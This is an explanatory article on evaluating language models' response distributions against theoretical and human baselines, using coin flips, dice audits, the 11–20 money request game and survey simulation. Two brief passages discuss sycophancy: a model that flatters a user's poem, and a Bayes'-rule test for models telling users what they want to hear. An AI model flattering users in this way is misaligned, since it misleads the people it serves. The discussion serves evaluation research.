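# Theoretical and human baselines in evaluating language-model behaviour

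## What a baseline is, with one game worked through

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), a sampling routine draws one at random according to those probabilities, and this repeats until the reply is complete. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers. An evaluator who asks a model the same question a thousand times can count how often it gives each possible answer, which is called its *response distribution*. A thousand people who answer the same question also have a response distribution.

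Whether a response distribution is biased, random, rational or humanlike depends on what it is compared with, which is called the *baseline*. Suppose a model asked to imagine a coin flip answers "heads" 70% of the time. Compared with a fair coin, the model has a bias of 20 percentage points towards heads. If 70% of people also answer "heads" when they imagine a flip, the model has no bias compared with people.

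A *theoretical baseline* is a distribution, or a constraint on distributions, derived from a formal rule, such as a fair coin's 50/50, Bayes' rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, or the equilibrium of a game. A *human baseline* is the distribution of responses from human participants who did the same task or a similar one. A *deviation* is a difference from a named baseline that is larger than sampling error would produce. Theoretical baselines mostly come from *normative* accounts of how one should act or judge, while human baselines are *descriptive* records of what people do. People often depart from theory, and where the gap is wide, no model can be close to both baselines.

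### Getting a distribution out of a model

Evaluators usually send the same request many times, ask for many answers in one reply, or read the model's token probabilities directly. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 textbook probability distributions. For each model and distribution, they sent 1,000 separate requests for a single number, with no shared memory between them, and also asked for 1,000 numbers in one reply. They then tested whether the numbers could have come from the distribution named in the prompt. The median model passed the test for one of the 15 distributions when it gave all the numbers in one reply. Ten of the 11 models passed for none when the requests were separate.

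The gap arises because a model's earlier answers within one reply are part of the text it continues, so many high numbers can make low ones more likely. Separate requests don't allow this correction, so any preference the model has repeats. In an extreme case from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model with its reasoning switched off returned only 42 when it had to pick uniformly from 1 to 100. The correction also makes draws depend on earlier ones, unlike rolls of a fair die. When Gu and colleagues listed all of Gemini-2.5-Pro's earlier draws in each new request, the digits 0 to 9 came out in roughly even proportions, but each draw tended to avoid the values just before it.

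The right procedure depends on how the human or theoretical figures arose. Separate requests are the fair comparison if each participant in an experiment answered once, but if each participant wrote out a run of twenty coin flips, the model should do the same.

Reading the token probabilities looks like a shortcut past all this. One request yields the whole distribution with no sampling error, provided that each answer is a single token and the model answers at once. But the figures can mislead. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the exact bias of a coin and then read off the probability of the token for heads, which was often far from the number in the prompt. On survey questions, where the models had to answer for groups such as Democrats or women, GPT-4's token probabilities lay 0.55 from the real answers,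 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A string of 30 answers from the same model lay 0.28 away. Equal shares for every option, which take no knowledge of anybody's opinions, score 0.36. So GPT-4 did worse than a blind guess by one reading and better by the other. (The string of 30 has an error of its own. Thirty draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.)

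Part of the problem is that token probabilities concentrate on one or two options where people's answers are more spread out, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also notes. Meister and colleagues add that this is especially true of models trained on human feedback. A *post-trained model* is a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, that has then had instruction and preference training.

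Models that write out their reasoning first are a harder case. Gu and colleagues point out that by the time such a model answers, its reasoning may already have committed it to one option, so the probability at that point reflects a single train of thought rather than the spread across many. They could avoid this only by switching the reasoning off. One model, OLMo-3 7B Think, then put 69% of its probability on the digit 3, when it should have put 10% on each digit. Evaluators of commercial models may be unable to get token probabilities at all. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them.

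Researchers can also ask the model for the percentages outright. GPT-4 came closer this way than by either of the other readings, at 0.23. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds the same tendency in most newer general-purpose models, but not in models trained specifically to imitate people in experiments. One of those, Centaur-70B, came second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for percentages. However, a stated distribution only describes behaviour. A model can report that a fair coin lands heads half the time and still answer "heads" on every flip, so stated percentages do not count as a response distribution here.

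*Temperature* is the setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before a token is drawn. The sampling routine raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "heads" 80% and "tails" 20%. The odds are four to one at T = 1, sixteen to one (94% and 6%) at T = 0.5, and two to one (67% and 33%) at T = 2. At T = 0 the routine always takes the likelier token. "Tails" stays less likely than "heads" at every finite temperature, so raising the temperature can weaken a preference but not remove it. Gu and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 10 and found none at which the models' numbers passed a test for the distribution in the prompt. At the highest settings, many replies no longer contained a usable number.

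Evaluators cannot always set the temperature, either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, cautions that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In those cases the evaluator measures the model as the company serves it.

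The prompt also affects the response distribution. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, and it favoured up. When they listed the words in a different order, it favoured left and right. A response distribution, and any deviation an evaluator finds in it, is therefore specific to the combination of model, prompt and settings.

### Theoretical baselines

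The least contentious theoretical baseline is a *distribution stated in the prompt*, because the user has asked for it. If the prompt tells the model to draw evenly from the digits 0 to 9, each digit should have a 10% probability. Zhao and colleagues used instructions of this type throughout, including one for a coin with a 70% chance of heads. In a more practical task, models wrote medical exam questions and had to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D.

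An *optimum derived from assumptions* takes more argument. Gu and colleagues describe a guard who can inspect one of four servers at a time, and an attacker who watches the guard's habits and then strikes the server with the least protection. The attack succeeds with probability 1 minus the smallest inspection share. Four shares that add up to 1 cannot all exceed a quarter, so the attacker always succeeds at least 75% of the time, and only an even split holds him to that. Three Gemini models in the guard's place let the success rate rise to between 96.6% and 99.9%. The even split is optimal on the assumptions that the attacker has learned the frequencies and that all four servers are worth the same. Put the payroll on server A and the optimum moves. (In this experiment the prompt also told the model to use equal probabilities, so the derived distribution and the stated one coincide. In most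 games an evaluator has only the derivation.)

A *coherence constraint* rules out some combinations of answers and leaves the rest open. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow 70% and no rain 50% has broken the rules of probability, but 70% and 30% would be fine, and so would 20% and 80%. Bayes' rule is a constraint of the same kind. Under it, the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is twice as likely when the claim is true, someone who started at even odds should move to two to one, or 67%, and someone who started at one to four should move to one to two, or 33%. Both are coherent, though they disagree about whether the claim is probably true. Since the constraint doesn't pick out a single distribution to measure a model's distance from, the evaluator can only check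 the model's answers against each other.

A model can therefore meet a coherence baseline and still fail to match a stated distribution. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gupta and others on biased coins. In that work, models often started from the wrong expectation but, after enough example flips, revised it broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

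### Human baselines

Human data also come in several kinds, which are suited to different questions. People can *produce* answers, such as a random number or a sequence of imaginary coin flips. They can *choose* from a list, such as the options in a survey or the moves in a game. Or they can *approve* of answers that someone else gave, by rating a reply or picking the better of two.

People's own behaviour can easily differ from the behaviour they approve of. A woman who would never tell a friend that his dull poem is brilliant may still give top marks to a reply that flatters her own poem. A model that flatters her matches what she approves of but not what she would say herself, so whether an evaluator calls it humanlike depends on which record is available. Surveys and economic experiments mostly record choices, while preference training uses approvals.

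The phrase "human baseline" has another use, which causes confusion. Meister and colleagues compared models with the survey answers of real Democrats, Republicans and so on, and with the ratings that 346 people gave to books they might read. Those are human baselines in the sense used here. But Meister and colleagues also paid crowd workers to *guess* how the groups had answered, and they use "human baseline" to mean the accuracy of those guesses, which measures how well people predict one another.

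### Distances and tests

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions, P and Q, differ. It is the mean of two sums over all the answers, one of P·log₂(P/M) and the other of Q·log₂(Q/M), where M is the average of P and Q. It ranges from 0 to 1.

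Neither measure accounts for how far apart two answers are. A model whose answer is 19 when people answer 18 scores as badly as one whose answer is 11. For numerical answers, some researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far the mismatched answers would have to move to match.

A *goodness-of-fit test* checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a distribution fixed in advance. The usual one for separate categories is the chi-square test, which divides the squared difference between the observed and expected counts for each answer by the expected count, then adds up the results. A *two-sample test* checks whether two samples could have come from the same unknown distribution. One version, the permutation test, pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the answers at random into two groups, and counts how often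 these groups differ by at least as much as the original samples did.

Which test to use depends on the baseline. A fair coin's 50/50 is exact, so only the model's sample is subject to chance, and a goodness-of-fit test is appropriate. Percentages from a hundred people are also subject to chance, and a goodness-of-fit test would treat these rough estimates as exact.

The result of a statistical test depends on the number of samples as well as the distance from the baseline. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01 from a fair one however many times you flip it, but a test will usually pass it after 1,000 flips and almost certainly reject it after 100,000. With enough samples, every imperfect model fails the test, even if nobody would notice its flaws. Guo and colleagues therefore report the size of the gap and leave out the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance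 alone.

### The 11–20 money request game

A game from experimental economics shows how much two baselines for the same question can differ. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) gave it to undergraduate economics students in Tel Aviv who had not yet studied game theory. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

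If the other player asks for 20, the best request is 19, which earns 39. If he expects that and asks for 19, the best request is 18, and so on down. No single request is safe, since the other player could always profit by undercutting it by one. The theoretical baseline is therefore a *Nash equilibrium* in mixed strategies, which here means a set of probabilities for choosing each request such that, if one player uses them, the other cannot gain by using different ones.

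Write p(x) for the probability that the other player requests x. A request of x then earns, on average, x + 20·p(x+1). A request of 20 earns exactly 20, because nobody can ask for 21. In equilibrium every request in use must earn the same, or players would drop the poorer ones. And 20 must be in use: if the highest request in use were, say, 18, it would never collect the bonus and would earn 18, when 20 was there for the taking. A gap lower down is impossible for the same reason, since the request just below the gap would never collect the bonus either. So, from 20 downwards without a break,

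x + 20·p(x+1) = 20, which gives p(x+1) = (20 − x)/20.

Setting x = 19 gives p(20) = 5%, and setting x = 18 gives p(19) = 10%. The next three steps give 15% on 18, 20% on 17 and 25% on 16, bringing the total to 75%. Another step would put 30% on 15 and bring the total to 105%, so 15 gets the remaining 25% instead. A request of 14 would then earn 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19, less than the 20 earned by any request from 15 to 20, so nobody makes it.

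The 108 students who played this version for real money chose differently.

| Request (shekels) | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 108 players (%) | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The two rows are close at 20 and 19 but differ below that. In equilibrium, players ask for 16 or 15 half the time, but only 7% of the students did. Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and almost all of them explained on the back of the form that they had started from 20 and undercut it by one, two or three steps. Arad and Rubinstein call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. The students who asked for less than 17 often described their choice as a guess.

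The absolute differences between the rows add up to 86 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.43 between people's choices and the equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein ran a chi-square test and got a p-value below 0.0001. We can check this result from the rounded percentages if we group all requests of 15 or less into one category, because nobody requests less than 15 in equilibrium and the test can't divide by an expected count of zero. The statistic is then about 45, and 11 would be enough to reject the equilibrium at the 5% level.

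### Three invented models

Suppose three models play the game many times. One plays the equilibrium exactly. Another splits evenly between 17 and 18. The third always chooses 19, an exaggerated version of how most of the models tested on this game behaved in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024).

| Invented model | Total variation from equilibrium | Total variation from people | Jensen-Shannon from equilibrium | Jensen-Shannon from people |
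|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the equilibrium | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 17 or 18, half each | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Always 19 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The model that splits between 17 and 18 shares 15 percentage points with the equilibrium at 18 and 20 at 17, an overlap of 35%, which leaves a distance of 0.65. It shares 30 and 32 points with people, which leaves a distance of 0.38. It is much further from the theoretical baseline than the model that plays the equilibrium, but slightly closer to the human one. The ranking reverses under both measures, though the margin on the human baseline is small enough that another sample of 108 students might reverse it again. The model that always says 19 comes last in every comparison.

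The equilibrium is a best response to an opponent who also plays it, but another strategy can earn more against other opponents. Against these students, a request of 17 earns an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels, a request of 16 earns 22.4, and no other request earns more than 20.4. A model maximising its average earnings against them should therefore request 17 every time. Its distance would be 0.80 from the equilibrium and 0.68 from the students' choices, and it would earn more than the first two invented models.

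A small change to the rules can also shift the human baseline without changing the theoretical one. Arad and Rubinstein gave 72 other students a version in which a request of 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. Nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium, so the equilibrium is unchanged. However, 47% of these students requested 19, up from 12% in the original game. The new human distribution is about 0.44 from the old one, as far as the original players were from the equilibrium. The model that always requests 19 is 0.53 from this new group, slightly closer than the equilibrium player at about 0.56 and much closer than the 17-or-18 model at 0.68.

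In another version, with 53 players, every request below 20 paid a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so deeper undercutting no longer cost more. This changes the equilibrium to 15% on each request from 20 down to 15 and 10% on 14. Yet the students' choices differed from the previous group's by only about 0.11. Any claim that a model is humanlike at this game has to specify both the version and the people it is compared with.

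### Four verdicts

With two baselines and some tolerance for what counts as a match, a model's response distribution can get one of four verdicts.

A model can match both the theoretical and the human baseline. It cannot do so at any strict tolerance in the original 11–20 game, because its distances from the equilibrium and from people must add up to at least the 0.43 that separates the two. It can match both where people behave as theory prescribes, or where the evaluator records too little to detect the difference. For example, requests for 20 make up 5% of the equilibrium and 6% of the students' choices, so an evaluator who counted only those requests would see almost no difference.

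A model can match *theory only*, as the one that plays the equilibrium does. Or it can match *people only*, as a model would if it reproduced the students' percentages, including the undercutters and guessers. The model that splits between 17 and 18 is the nearest of the three to the students, but its distance of 0.38 is still too large to count as a match.

A model can also match *neither* baseline, and it can do so in very different ways. An even blend of the equilibrium and the students' choices lies between the two, about 0.21 from each, so it matches neither at a tolerance of 0.1. The model that always says 19 also matches neither, at 0.90 from the equilibrium and 0.88 from the students' choices, but it has a habit that neither baseline accounts for.

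## The case for a theoretical baseline

The simplest reason to judge a model by a formal rule is that the user has often supplied one. If a teacher asks a model for quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and 55% of the correct answers are C, the model has failed at the task, even if a human quiz writer would also have favoured C.

A derived target also has no sampling error, whereas another 108 students would have produced somewhat different percentages in the 11–20 game. Because the target is exact, an evaluator can calculate how far a perfect sampler's results would differ from it by chance. In 100 flips of a fair coin, for example, the share of heads differs from 50% by 4 percentage points on average. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, subtract this expected difference from a model's measured distance and call the remainder "excess"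 total variation. A model that answers "heads" in 56 of 100 flips is 0.06 from a fair coin, but its excess is only about 0.02. With a human baseline, the correction can only be estimated, because nobody knows the exact distribution that the participants' answers came from.

Researchers can extend a theoretical baseline to new tasks with almost no extra work. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 101 coins, with the chance of one outcome rising from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. The researchers knew the right answer for every coin without recruiting anybody. A human baseline with 100 answers per coin would take 10,100 answers, and the researchers would need a fresh set whenever they reworded the question. A theoretical baseline also doesn't depend on who signed up for the experiment.

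### The dice audit

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models this way at default settings, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and open models such as Llama 4 Scout. They sorted their 15 distributions into three tiers. The first has an even spread between 0 and 1, the bell curve, and a coin flip with a 70% chance of heads. The second has four distributions with restricted ranges, such as the number of heads in ten flips. The third has eight that are heavy-tailed or otherwise complicated, including the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no average.

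The three distributions with discrete outcomes were checked with a chi-square goodness-of-fit test, and the twelve continuous ones with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of numbers at or below each value in the two samples and takes the largest gap between the shares. A model failed if a gap that large had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance.

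That test compared each model's numbers with 1,000 numbers from a statistics library, which is less precise than comparing them with the exact curve. With 1,000 numbers on each side, a model fails only if the gap reaches about 0.073, whereas a gap of 0.051 from the exact curve would be enough. The audit was therefore more lenient than it needed to be, but the models still mostly failed.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
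|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (11 models on each distribution) | 33 | 44 | 88 |
| Passes with 1,000 numbers in one reply | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Passes with 1,000 separate requests | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o passed six of the 15 distributions (40%) in the one-reply condition, where all the models together had 18 passes. Kimi-K2 came next with 20%, and three models passed none. The only pass with separate requests was Llama 4 Scout's, on the coin. These results don't quite support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls steadily as the distributions become more complex. The second tier was harder than the third, and GPT-4o passed all three distributions in the first tier, none of the four in the second, and three of the eight in the third.

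With 1,000 draws, a model can fail a test because of a fairly small flaw, so the distances matter more than the pass rates. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, most models' separate answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.15 to 0.20 from the target. A model that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Qwen3-32B scored 0.51, about as bad as answering 0 every time. On the 70% coin, eight of the 11 models were between 0.27 and 0.32 from the target, and a model that always gave the more likely side would be about 0.3 away.

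Skewed choices also appear in ordinary work. When six of the models wrote medical exam questions, GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. In another task, the models had to write image prompts that each described a person in a coat, with the coats spread evenly over seven colours, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

### Why a list can succeed where single draws fail

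With separate requests, the model draws from the same distribution every time. Its measured distance from the target is a fixed mismatch plus sampling noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, but more requests don't reduce the mismatch.

Within one reply, the model can correct itself, but errors can also build up. When Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for lists of different lengths, the fit improved at first as the lists got longer, then got steadily worse beyond about 1,000 numbers.

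In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities while models wrote such lists. In one task, the digit 4 had to make up 20% of the list and each of the other eight digits 10%. Several models, including Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, usually put more than 90% of their probability on a single digit at each step. Yet the finished lists missed the target shares by only about 2.4 percentage points per digit on average, because the favoured digit kept changing.

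A model like that would presumably give nearly the same number every time if it gave one number per request, because it would never get past the first step. This is an inference, since Gu, Pang and colleagues tested only lists for distributions stated in the prompt, but it has some direct support. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu and colleagues asked for many separate lists, and the first numbers of those lists did not follow the target distribution. For the bell curve, the lists always began within a very narrow range.

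A list can have the right proportions without being random. In the same experiments, some lists repeated every ten numbers. A list that repeats 0 to 9 in order has exactly 10% of each digit and would pass a chi-square test perfectly, but anybody could predict the next number. Theory also provides a baseline for this, since independent draws should not correlate with earlier ones, and an evaluator can check for that with the same data.

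Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, found the opposite with the early LLaMA models, which were generally closer to the target in single draws than in sequences. Most of those were base models, and the prompts contained up to ten example draws. The one instruction-tuned model in the comparison did worse than its base model. Post-training may therefore be partly why single draws are so poor, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

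### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

The models fail even though they understand the request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o five simple target distributions. Its average total variation distance from the targets was 0.52 when it gave one answer per request, but 0.03 when it stated the probabilities in a single reply.

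Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in practically all of 200 requests. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When they told it to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 and never give 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 every time. The instructions affected which answer the model gave, but it gave only the most likely answer in each distribution, or one of them if there was a tie. For some target distributions, the favoured answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Turning those odds into 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

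Gu and colleagues found the same gap in models that reason before they answer. The models described the distribution correctly in their written reasoning but then made a biased choice. To find out which step failed, the researchers put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into a draw from the target distribution.

In one example, the model was given the number 0.639 and had to choose evenly among seven colours. Qwen3-32B multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded down to 4, and counted along the list from zero to reach purple. This method correctly gives every colour the same chance. When given such a number, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for an even spread over ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion passed the test for a bell curve. Without it, every model failed by a very large margin.

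The difficulty therefore lies in producing the random number. When Gu and colleagues asked the models to invent their own starting number, the bias came back. Letting the models run code did not fully fix the problem, because the environment started its random number generator from the same state each time. The models wrote sensible programs, but these kept returning the same values until the prompt told the models to set the starting state from the clock.

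More recent models have the same problem. Guo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its answers and the target's was 0.717. A model that answered about 0.72 every time would get that score and the Wasserstein distance of 0.300 that they also report. They then had the model write two random-looking strings and compare them character by character to make its own random number. Both strings favour the same characters, so the comparison cancels much of the bias, and the gap fell to 0.141. The remaining errors across the models shrank further when a program supplied the strings.

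An exact target can also help to bring a model's probabilities closer to the correct ones. Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to a small Qwen model, which put 67.8% of its probability on heads. They then trained the model on a range of distributions, rewarding each answer by the difference between its target probability and how often it came up in the model's other draws. After training, the model's probability of heads for that coin fell to 4.1%. The reward is easy to calculate because the prompt states the target probabilities.

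### How rejection sampling corrects a biased coin

Xiao and colleagues first showed that Llama-3.1-70B could judge coin flips much better than it could produce them. Given 100 flips from a Python program, it was good at ruling out coins that could not have produced them. When it judged its own flips, its judgement rarely matched the coin it was meant to imitate, unless that coin always landed the same way.

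Their remedy adapts rejection sampling, an old statistical method. A program proposes outcomes from a distribution that is easy to sample from, and the model only decides whether to keep each one. Suppose the target is 20% heads and the program flips a fair coin. A fair coin gives too many heads, so the model should keep every tail and only some of the heads.

In general, the probability of keeping an outcome x is P(x)/(M·Q(x)), where P is the target, Q is the distribution of the proposals, and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). Dividing by M keeps the probabilities from exceeding 1. Here P/Q is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for heads and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for tails, so M is 1.6. The model should keep tails with probability 1.6/1.6 = 1 and heads with probability 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. Out of 1,000 proposals, that leaves 500 tails and 125 heads, so 125/625 = 20% of the kept outcomes are heads.

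This helps even though keeping a head 25% of the time is itself a biased coin flip, which models are bad at. Suppose the model keeps heads 35% of the time. Then 175 heads survive alongside the 500 tails, and the final share is about 26%. A model with the same 10-point error in direct sampling would give 30%. The error shrinks because half of the decisions (the tails) need no randomness, and Llama got those almost entirely right. When the target is a fair coin, the model should keep every flip, so all the randomness comes from the program.

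Xiao and colleagues measured the improvement by adding up the total variation distances for all 101 coins. With direct sampling, Llama's total was 19.81, or about 0.20 per coin. Rejection sampling reduced it to 6.08, or 0.06 per coin. Even a perfect sampler would score about 3, because 100 flips seldom match the stated percentage exactly. Rejection sampling therefore removed roughly four fifths of the avoidable error. They also tested GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5, and in most cases the total fell by more than half.

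Some of this gain came from the wording of the prompt. With the program's randomness removed but the language of accepting and rejecting kept, Llama's total still fell to 11.86. The model often got the arithmetic wrong by leaving out M. When it was told how to do the calculation properly, the benefit of the wording nearly vanished (18.45), but the full method still scored 7.36. The method itself is therefore the better explanation for most of the gain.

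### When people's answers don't matter

In tasks like these, data on human behaviour would not help even if they cost nothing to collect. Suppose a charity sells 100 raffle tickets and asks a model to draw the winner. If people who think of a random number pick 37 four times as often as they should, a model that matches them is unfair to the other 99 buyers, because it gives the holder of ticket 37 four times the fair chance of winning.

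A randomised drug trial has the same requirement, for a different reason. Suppose the model assigning patients avoids long runs, as a person inventing a random sequence might. After three patients in a row have received the drug, a doctor can guess that the next will get the placebo, and may hold back a patient they want treated. The two groups then differ in more than the treatment. Randomisation protects the trial because nobody can predict the next assignment, and how people make up sequences is irrelevant to whether the model's assignments are predictable.

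The guard who chooses which server to inspect is in a similar position. If she neglects one, the fact that most people would have done the same does not excuse her.

A stated target can still come from human data. In the coat task, Zhao and colleagues took the percentages for gender and ethnicity from the US Census. But once those figures are in the prompt, the model's job is to match them, regardless of how human writers would have described people in coats.

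### Behaviours with no formal target

The main objection to a theoretical baseline is that most requests people make of language models don't have one. No theorem determines how often a story should end happily, or what share of people who describe a miserable job should be told to quit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that all their targets were explicit, while real situations often leave the distribution unstated.

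Opinion surveys need a human baseline because no formula gives the share of Americans who hold an opinion. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions in the role of various Americans, and its answers were at a distance of 0.46 from those of actual respondents. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. Even where a formula exists, as in games, people can dispute whether it is the right one.

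Defenders of theoretical baselines reply that coherence constraints still apply, since an evaluator can test them without knowing the right distribution. One such constraint is that the same question in different words should get the same response distribution. Xiao and colleagues described each of their coins in four equivalent ways. Llama's total error was 25.36 when the prompt gave only the chance of a 1, and 12.50 when it gave the chances of both outcomes with 1 listed first. Its behaviour must therefore have changed with the wording, and an evaluator who didn't know the intended probabilities could have discovered this by comparing the two sets of flips.

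The same check works for the question about the miserable job. The share of replies that advise quitting should not depend on whether "quit" or "stay" comes first in the question. If a model predicts that it would advise quitting 60% of the time but does so every time, at least one of those two figures is wrong, whatever the ideal figure is. Researchers can similarly use Bayes' rule to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by comparing how much a model's stated beliefs change with how much the evidence should change them.

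These tests only catch contradictions, though. A model could pass them all if it told everyone to quit, however they phrased the question, and openly said that it would.

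## The case for a human baseline

Defenders of a human baseline argue that when a question has no formal target, the only standard available is what people do. They also point to studies in which a model replaces human participants, where the whole purpose is for the model to match people.

### When a model stands in for people

Recruiting participants is slow and expensive, so some researchers have models answer surveys and play economic games instead. An economist who wants to know how households would react to a new tax can describe the tax to a model a thousand times and count the answers. The results are useful only if they resemble how a thousand households would react.

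A model that stands in for people has to match both their typical answer and the spread of their behaviour. Suppose 55% of households would save a windfall and 45% would spend it. A model that always gives the more common answer predicts no extra spending.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models on two questions from a household survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, about what a household would do if its future earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. Each question has seven possible answers. The models answered as 1,000 real respondents, and the prompts included each respondent's age, education, income bracket and other details.

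The researchers measured the distance from the real answers with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon divergence but has no fixed maximum. An even split over the seven answers scored 0.66, and all but two of the language models scored between 1.22 and 2.47. Assuming that every answer was equally common would therefore have matched the real households more closely than most of the models did.

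Some measures of humanlikeness fail to detect this problem. In one version of the Turing test, which Saxena and colleagues also used, a program draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. In the 11–20 game, a model that always requested 17 would win 68% of the time, because 17 was the most popular request and 68% of the students chose something else. The students themselves would win just under 40% of the time against one another. The model would therefore score as more human than the students, even though it never makes the choices that 68% of them made.

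The missing variety can also lead to bad decisions. In an earlier field experiment, applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of applicants who took the flexible job changed gradually, because some applicants valued flexibility more than others did. When Saxena and colleagues gave language models the same choices, the models switched abruptly from one job to the other. An employer who relied on the models would expect a small pay cut to deter either no applicants or nearly all of them.

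### Questions with no correct answer

A human baseline can also be useful for tasks that don't involve simulation. For example, "apple", "mango" and "quince" are all correct answers to "name a fruit", and no theorem determines how often each should come up.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers in 95 categories, such as trees, tools and cheeses, and used one more prompt to ask for any word at all. Nearly every model answered each of the 96 prompts eight times, in separate requests. The first version, in July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105.

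The models answered "oak" 95% of the time for trees and "hammer" 95% of the time for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When the models could pick any English word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The one-word limit doesn't explain the pattern, since "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh removed the limit.

Word frequency in written English does not predict the models' answers, and there is no obvious reason why it should set the target for them. If the models had drawn from their own pool of answers in proportion to word frequency, their most common answer would have made up 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it accounted for only four of 828 answers for vegetables.

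Parikh compared the models with published norms from a study in which US students, in about 2004, listed as many members of each category as they could. The norms record how many students gave each answer first. In the 20 categories that the two studies share, the most common first answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people said oak first. The models also rarely gave the answer that was second most common among people. For example, 14% of people named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it in only three of 828 answers.

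The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The exceptions were occupations, which was nearly a tie, and countries. In the countries category, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others.

These figures pool eight answers from each model but only one from each person, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The *effective number of answers* was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

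The two procedures still differ, because the students wrote lists and the models gave single answers. Wording can also affect the answers a great deal. Diamond made up 30% of answers when the prompt said "a gemstone", but 88% when it said "a precious stone", the wording used in the norms. For the six categories whose wording differed from the norms, Parikh reran the prompts with the norms' wording on the original 44 models.

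### How to count effective answers

Counting the different answers can mislead, because an answer given once adds as much to the count as an answer given a thousand times. The effective number of answers is the number of equally common answers that would give the same amount of variety.

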